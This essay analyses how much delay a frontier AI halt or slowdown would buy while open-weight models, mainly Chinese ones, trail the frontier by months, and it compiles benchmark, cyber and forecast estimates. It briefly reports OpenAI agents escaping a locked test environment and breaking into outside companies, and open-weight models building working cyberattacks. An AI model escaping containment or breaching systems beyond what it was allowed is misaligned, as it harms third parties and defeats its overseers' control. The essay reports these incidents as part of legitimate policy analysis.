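# How much time a halt to frontier AI buys when open-weight models keep advancing

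## The argument and the kinds of halt it applies to

In a frontier AI halt, the companies that build the most capable AI models stop developing more capable ones, either by choice or under government order. The idea has circulated since at least 2023 and gained support inside the industry in 2026. By July of that year, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In November, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

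A common objection to a halt is that some developers would not take part. Some companies, the strongest of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, and these trail the best models by some months. If the leading developers stopped and these companies carried on, the companies would eventually reach the level at which the leaders stopped. The halt would have protected the world from that level of capability only until then.

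"Frontier" here means the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached. The public frontier is the best model that outsiders can use. The internal frontier is the best model a developer has built but not released, and it can be well ahead of the public one. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

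### Open weights and why nobody can recall them

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes them as the settings the model learns during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power (compute) can run the model.

Most frontier models stay in their developers' data centers. Customers send requests to the company's servers and receive only the model's answers. The company can therefore close an account, filter requests, replace the model with a corrected version or turn it off, and a government can make it do any of these things with a single order. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models on national security grounds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic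 Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

No such order would work on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can take the file off its website, but it has no access to the copies on other people's machines, which run without contacting it. The owners of those copies can also train them further, including to remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. To end the use of such a model, an authority would have to find every copy, or every set of machines able to run one. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so searching for machines would be easier than searching for files, but still much harder than giving an order to a company.

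Theft creates much the same situation, since the developer can't control a stolen copy either. The two main reasons Anthropic gave for its delay in November were the security of its weights and the quality of the next model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend.

### The premises

Set out in full, the objection has five premises. Different evidence bears on each.

1. The halt freezes the frontier. While it lasts, no participating developer gets beyond the capability it had when the halt began (the frozen level). Whether that is true depends on which activities stop.
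2. The halt does not bind open-weight developers. The relevant evidence is what these developers and their governments have said and done about restraint, and whether a halt by the leaders would also cut off the chips that the others use.
3. Open-weight developers keep advancing at their present pace. Here it matters how much of that pace they owe to the frontier itself: to its ideas, its people, its compute, and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a purely American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distill from and to steal.
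4. Open-weight developers are some months behind. Benchmarks and release dates give an estimate of this lag, which is a backward-looking quantity: how long ago the frontier stood where the best open-weight model stands now.
5. When they reach the frozen level, they publish the weights. People who make the argument seldom state this premise, but it does need stating. A company that reached the frozen level and kept the model on its own servers would have caught up without putting anything beyond recall. The evidence is the developers' release record and their governments' attitude to publication.

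If all five are true, then after those months the frozen level is available in a form that nobody can switch off.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. The lag describes the past, while the conclusion is about catch-up time, the time from the start of the halt until an open-weight model reaches the frozen level. The two are equal only if followers, the developers behind the frontier, now progress as fast as the leaders did over the same range of capability. That requires more than followers keeping up their present pace, particularly if the leaders have been speeding up. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to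 help from AI.

### Who uses the argument

People with opposite aims rely on this argument. Opponents of a pause made an early version of it in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. They expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries, while capabilities kept improving steadily, if somewhat more slowly, elsewhere. As developers outside the pause caught up, pressure to lift it would grow. Lifting it in a hurry could cause a sudden jump in capability, which these opponents considered the most dangerous way for AI to advance. They also expected the least safety-minded researchers to move to wherever the work was still legal.

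By early 2026 some advocates of much stronger measures had taken up the same reasoning to object to nearly all safety work at the leading companies, including halts. Even if a company aligned its models perfectly, vetted every customer and blocked every misuse, they argue, an open-weight model would soon reach the same capability without any of those protections. They conclude that governments should stop the production and sale of new AI chips for data centers, because chip factories are much harder to hide than software. They see the lag as a reason to halt more of the industry, whereas the opponents in 2023 had cited progress elsewhere as a reason to leave it alone.

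The people who would have to carry out a halt also make this argument. Axios reported in July 2026 that US labs and policymakers feared losing the lead to China if they slowed down alone, because Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap and spreading advanced capabilities beyond any one company or government's control.

That fear combines two separate losses. The first is the strategic loss of the lead to a rival country, which has to pass the frozen level but need not publish anything. The second is the loss of control over a dangerous capability, which happens once a follower reaches the frozen level and publishes its model. A Chinese company that drew level and kept its weights private would worry an American strategist a good deal, but somebody could still turn the model off. If an American company published a model at the frozen level, no rival would take the lead, but the halt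 would no longer keep the capability under control.

### Anthropic on a pause by one company

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems taking over the work of AI development, closes with this question. Anthropic says that slowing down would probably be good if it could give society time to prepare, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

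Anthropic thinks a single lab could pause immediately but that this would achieve little. It would change which lab is in front without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. A meaningful pause, in its view, needs several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with some way for each to check that the others have stopped. Checking is hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many other uses. A lab that quietly continues may also take the lead. The parties would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides. If a way to check existed, Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same.

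Anthropic has an interest in this reasoning, since it makes its money at the frontier and the reasoning allows it to continue until others agree to stop. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong. But the condition doesn't specify whether a developer several months behind counts as "near the frontier", and the open-weight objection is about those developers. Every lab at the frontier could meet Anthropic's condition while the developers behind them kept going.

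### What Amodei's essays commit Anthropic to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that autumn in two essays. In the earlier one, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI's growing role in building its own successors, together with a breach of outside systems by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, called for slower improvement in capabilities. He set out three steps:

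- independent evaluators working inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee
- common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He described the aim as gaining an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

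In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, the technology's benefits, and his belief that safe development is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

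Anthropic adopted four voluntary measures. It delayed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Nolan reported that it was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. The embedded evaluators had begun work. Anthropic would also try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this wait as a small first step toward a speed limit. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

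Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He measures a delay against the lead it uses up, as the open-weight objection does. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that the US has other ways of restraining China and enough of an advantage that it can take reasonable precautions.

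None of this amounts to a frontier halt. A delay in training and a pause in releases affect the frontier quite differently, but news coverage of the November essay did not consistently distinguish them. The Associated Press reported a delay in training. Fortune's headline referred to a pause on the release of the next model, though the article described the delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

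### Four halts, and whether each one freezes the frontier

A company can hold back releases, pause training runs, stop capability research, or shut down systems that are already running.

A halt on releases lets companies keep developing stronger models internally. Open-weight developers would still catch up with the last released model, so the objection applies in full to publicly available models. But by the time they did, the leading companies might have far stronger models in-house, which they could use to prepare defenses or speed up their own research. A halt on releases also does nothing to prevent accidents inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Those agents were in a test, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them.

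A pause in training runs restricts more of a company's work, though less than the name suggests. Researchers can still look for better methods with small experiments and improve models that are already pretrained. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway, which public information does not settle. Developers can also use better methods found during the pause once it ends, so they quickly recover some of the lost progress. This is one of two reasons why *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes restricting the internal use of new models but not their training. The other is that a rule against further training would tempt developers to submit fewer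 intermediate versions for testing.

Pauses of this sort have happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release among the setbacks that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

The objection requires the internal frontier to stop advancing, which happens only if capability research stops, including work on algorithms and experiments as well as large training runs. No leading company has announced such a stop. People have proposed partial versions, which slow the frontier without stopping it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish three. A cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to capability research. A deployment lag requires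 researchers to work with AI models that are some months old. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability from assisting with AI research. They rate caps as about as good as the other two or slightly better, and would ideally combine them, since a cap slows progress immediately and a lag or freeze does more in the long run. Under any of these rules the frontier keeps advancing slowly, so followers who reach the level it was at when the rule took effect are still behind the leaders.

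Shutting down running systems differs from the other three measures because it takes away capability that people already have. If the leading companies withdrew their hosted models, the best model available to the public would immediately be the best open-weight one. The public would lose the extra capability of the hosted models until followers caught up. A shutdown does not stop research unless the order also covers models used inside the companies. Of the four measures, it is the most useful against a model that is already doing harm, but it is also the only one that does not work at all on open-weight models.

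### How much delay partial measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might accelerate, has estimated the effects of several of these measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The setback is this short because, as noted above, research does not stop. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

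Waiting periods do better in the same modeling. A 60 to 90 day wait before new AI models may assist with AI research delays the full automation of that research by about 2 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is modest because researchers keep using the best AI model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI-driven research accelerates itself, by a year. In their illustrative example, capability research starts at 64 percent of compute.

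| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
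| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimated delays depend heavily on their assumptions. For the 60 to 90 day wait, Lifland assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He calls this generous, and Amodei's proposal is indeed narrower, covering only models with significantly greater capabilities. Under that proposal, a developer could use many small improvements immediately. The 14-day figures are based on the wait staying in force throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment. Larsen and Dean also start their cap in January 2027. Lifland's figures for the waiting periods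 are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be well above or below them.

The findings in the table also all depend on one picture of how AI speeds up AI research, so they don't independently confirm each other. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean wrote for the same group. Nobody has yet observed a waiting period or a cap in operation at a frontier company. The ordering is more believable than the individual numbers. A single delay to one stage of training sets a developer back only slightly if everything else continues, while a rule that applies again to each new model, or that permanently takes compute away from research, sets it back more.

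These figures estimate how much later a capability first appears anywhere. They don't directly measure how fast open-weight developers catch up, but they do show where the open-weight objection has force. Anthropic's six weeks delay the first appearance by a few days, and a 14-day wait delays it by weeks. Both delays are far shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the usual upper limit of the American lead over China. They are short because work continues inside the halting company, and they would be just as short if open-weight models did not exist. Followers become the main constraint only when a measure holds the leaders back for about as long as the followers need to catch up. A full stop to capability research would do that if it lasted. A 15 percent cap might too. If it applied only to American companies and delayed them by a year, a follower less than a year behind that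 kept up the leaders' old pace could reach the milestone before they did.

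## How far behind the frontier open-weight models are

On the most recent general comparison, the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was about three months behind the best closed model (one that people can use only through its developer's servers). Other estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about one month to ten. These estimates are based on different tests and rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another, and some are much more relevant to a halt than others.

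### How to measure a lag

The basic way to measure the gap is to take the best open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test, and count the time between their release dates (yaroslavvb, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026).

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the model matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. An estimate from the week after a big open-weight release will therefore show a much smaller lag than one from the week before, even if no developer has changed pace.

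The lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers since October 23, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Counted from that day, the lag was only 52 days.

Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts also need a rule for what counts as catching up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes several. Comparing an open-weight model with the closed model that scores just above it gives a shorter lag, while comparing it with the one just below gives a longer lag. Another method fits smooth trend lines to the scores of open-weight and closed models over time and measures the distance between the lines. The research group Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up, which makes a large difference to the estimated lag.

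### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. It is useful for comparing models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. Comparing models released years apart therefore requires combining many benchmarks, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. As scaling01 explains, it gives each model a single number for its capability, C, and each benchmark two numbers: a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is then

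score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point, and so how well the benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch fits all these numbers together to best reproduce the scores it has collected. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took tests in common with both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

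A single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics scores somewhere in the middle. The scores are also uncertain, especially for models that few people have tested. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 in May 2026, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week as Kimi K2.6.

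### Estimates of the general lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in score was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's 2024 estimate of about a year is now out of date. The lag has varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

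Epoch repeated the exercise in May 2026. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, and the average difference was 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11). The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because it is well within the uncertainty of the earlier figure and the two estimates cover periods of very different length.

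The four-month estimate depends on how Epoch AI treats ties. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If it must have the higher score outright, Epoch finds an average lag of six months. The lenient rule also favors models with few test results, because greater uncertainty makes a tie more likely. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure may therefore understate the remaining gap.

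Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate is based on METR's measurements of the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time were four months, the figure scaling01 uses, the same advantage would amount to a lag of only 3.2 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink because closed models are improving faster, even if open-weight models get no closer in ability.

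Most of the shortest estimates come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Using a June 2026 version, yaroslavvb found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), was 3.4 months behind the frontier. Earlier record-setting open-weight models were 2.2 to 9.8 months behind at release.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a trend line through such data and found that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. He didn't believe this forecast, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, by Raschka's measure. Raschka used another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, because the company changes the tests in its main index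 from one version to the next. This is also why Kimi K3 could score 57 on the main index in July and its successor, K3.1 Pro, only 55 in October.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and argues that this is better than looking at a single long trend. A closed developer opens each era with a new kind of model, and the others then work out how it was done and catch up. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis says the catch-up time is halving with each era, but six months is well over half of 8.5. Three eras are also few to draw a trend from, particularly since SemiAnalysis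 chose the eras, the models and the benchmarks itself.

### Public and private tests

Developers can train models to do well on a benchmark if its questions, or close imitations of them, are public. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, public benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than it is.

A comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 suggests that open-weight models are further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 60 percent, and an open-weight model passing it. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen. On both sets, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, and has grown since.

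Some of the difference may have other causes. To keep the questions private, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty setups can lower the scores. Several of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which could raise closed models' scores and so lengthen the apparent lag. The analysis also used only about 110 data points, and deciding which ones to accept took a lot of judgment. The private figure of 8 to 10 months could easily be too high, but it would take many such errors to bring it down to the public one.

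Epoch AI accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and says its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. The gap might be even larger on real work, since no developer can train for all of it in advance.

### Kimi K3 on different tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that Moonshot's selection included no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or work with very long documents, and hardly any serious mathematics.

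On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were released 49 and 37 days before it, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The lag on the ECI was longer, at 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 from the first available results, which placed Kimi K3 alongside GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, released by OpenAI in February and March.

The second range looks more precise than it is because it treats the score of 155.5 as exact, when the 90 percent interval around it runs from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May figures, closed models reached the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, so the true lag on this scale could be from about three to seven months. Even the low end is longer than the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

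Most of the disagreement comes from what the two indexes contain. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight in its index to agent tasks and fairly short programming problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. The ECI has no fixed weights and accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better measure of general capability.

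Training for public tests can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 also did very well on a private benchmark. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the model came second to Fable 5 and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of realistic office work whose data the company has never published. However, it needed nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own agent benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues say their firm still prefers Fable 5 for daily work.

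Kimi K3 seems to have been within weeks of the public frontier in programming and office tasks, but several months behind in mathematics. Anyone who cites the "one to two months" figure to object to a halt is generalizing from the areas where open-weight models are strongest.

### The lag in hacking ability

Among dangerous capabilities, hacking has the most measurements of the lag, and Kimi K3 was weak at it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study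 shows* (2026).

Other open-weight models were better. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the same month. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, it performed like closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

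AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from the first nine months of 2025. It gave less weight to the simulated networks because it had fewer of them. It thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warned that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

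*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports that GLM-5.3, which Zhipu launched in August, scored where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. The estimate uses a special version of the ECI in which Epoch combined several hacking benchmarks. Security researchers at Lyptus had found a similar lag of 5.7 months for an earlier generation of models, based on the length of the hacking tasks they could complete, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. CyberGym, a benchmark built from real security flaws, would on its own suggest no lag, since GLM-5.3 reportedly beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on it, but the model did less well than Western models on other security tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

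| What the estimate measures | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (ECI) | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability (ECI) | January – May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without ties | Epoch AI |
| General capability (Intelligence Index) | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
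| General capability (Progress Index) | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking (tasks and simulated networks) | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking (Cyber ECI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

A model can be months behind and still be dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight rivals, but Epoch AI has reported similar evidence. Its *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, includes a test from October in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

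### Which lag matters for a halt

The estimates so far all use release dates, so they measure how far open-weight models are behind the best publicly released models. A halt to capability research would freeze the frontier at the best models inside the labs, and open-weight models would have further to go to reach those.

Open-weight models are further behind companies' internal models than behind public ones, by an amount that depends on how long companies keep new models to themselves. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same capability, in June. Cloutier and colleagues estimate the delay at 114 days, assuming that Mythos finished training in mid-February. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic's models were gaining 18 to 25 ECI points a year, depending on whether the trend includes Mythos. At that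 rate, they would gain 6 to 8 points in 114 days, which is about the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

If a delay of this length is typical, open-weight models trail the internal frontier by the public lag plus three or four months. For general capability, that is roughly 6 to 10 months, close to Amodei's 6 to 12. This is a rough estimate based on one model from one company. Other delays have been shorter, and some have been longer, such as the 218 days between GPT-4's completion and its release.

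The relevant capability depends on why governments order the halt. If the reason is hacking, the lag in hacking is the relevant one, and it has recently been longer than the lag on general indexes. The two lags can also change independently. Moonshot says it removed hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Since then, the open-weight model with the best general scores may well not be the most dangerous one. An open-weight model needs to catch up only in the dangerous capability to pose a risk. GLM-5.3 mattered for security even though Kimi K3 did better on general tests. There is much less evidence about biological weapons and other dangers, and AISI says explicitly that its results for hacking can't be carried over to other capabilities.

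The time a halt buys also depends on who stays outside it. If one American company stopped alone, other American companies would be the first to reach its level, and may already have. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped, the next model to reach their level might still be closed. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released 12 days later, scored 151.6, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

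The open-weight lag is the relevant one when a halt covers every leading American developer, or when the concern is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. In either case, the Chinese companies are the main ones that matter. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the public frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government order to all American companies would also bind Amazon.

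For the strategic race, unpublished Chinese models also matter. Public data can't show how advanced they are, so the time until the first rival matches the frontier is more uncertain than the time until the first open-weight release does, and probably shorter.

### The held-back releases of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, the publicly available frontier advanced more slowly while companies kept training new models. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* compared this to a race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake. scaling01 believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because it was unclear whether they could legally release them, and presumed in July that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training. The White House had also introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks. The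 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the framework did not cover open-weight models.

During these months open-weight models appeared to catch up quickly. The gap on the ECI fell from an average of 8 points between January and May to 5 on September 1, according to Mozilla. Then the American companies released their new models, and by late October two of them scored above 166 on the ECI, more than 10 points ahead of Kimi K3's preliminary score. Kimi K3's successor has since closed part of the gap, at least on the Artificial Analysis indexes.

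Only the public frontier stood still over the summer while open-weight models gained on it, so the period was not a real trial of a halt. The gap between two scores also shrinks whenever the higher one stops rising, even if the lower one is rising no faster than before. If scaling01 was right that Fable 5.1 was finished by mid-July, Anthropic had that level of capability at least 111 days before Moonshot published a model to match it, compared with the 64 days between the two releases.

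The timing also makes Kimi K3 poor evidence of how followers would do in a halt. Moonshot must have planned the model and done much of the training before the summer began, when new American models were still coming out every few weeks. Its performance therefore reflects how followers do when they can learn from an advancing frontier. Even during the slowdown, they could study and use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both only weeks old, and the leading companies continued their research. In a long halt on capability research, followers would eventually run out of new frontier models to learn from, and a few months of delayed releases can't show how fast they would advance then.

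The summer resembles a halt on releases alone. The companies that had held back kept a lead, but it became visible only when they released their next models.

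## Why the lag and the catch-up time can differ

The lag is a backward-looking measure that anyone can work out from test scores and release dates. A government considering a halt would rather know the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast of how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier.

Once a follower has matched a leading model, the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps between them are the same length and differ only in the date assigned to them. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same benchmark thresholds 4.3 months later, in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, the spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, uses the backward-looking gap, which it dates to January 2025. The forward-looking gap would be dated to September 2024. The comparison uses the later date because many recent gaps are still open.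 Followers have closed only the short gaps among those that opened in the past few months, so an average of the closed gaps would make followers look faster than they are.

The lag would be a good forecast of the catch-up time if both sides kept their current pace, but a halt stops the leaders' progress.

### When Chinese models might match Mythos

The most detailed forecast dates from July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. After estimating that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, scaling01 extended the trends in Chinese models' ECI scores to project when those models would reach 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7.

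| Trend extended | Forecast date | Months after April 7 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's models | December 23, 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Zhipu's models | December 31, 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
| Best Chinese model at each date | March 7, 2027 | 11 | 8.7–14.4 |

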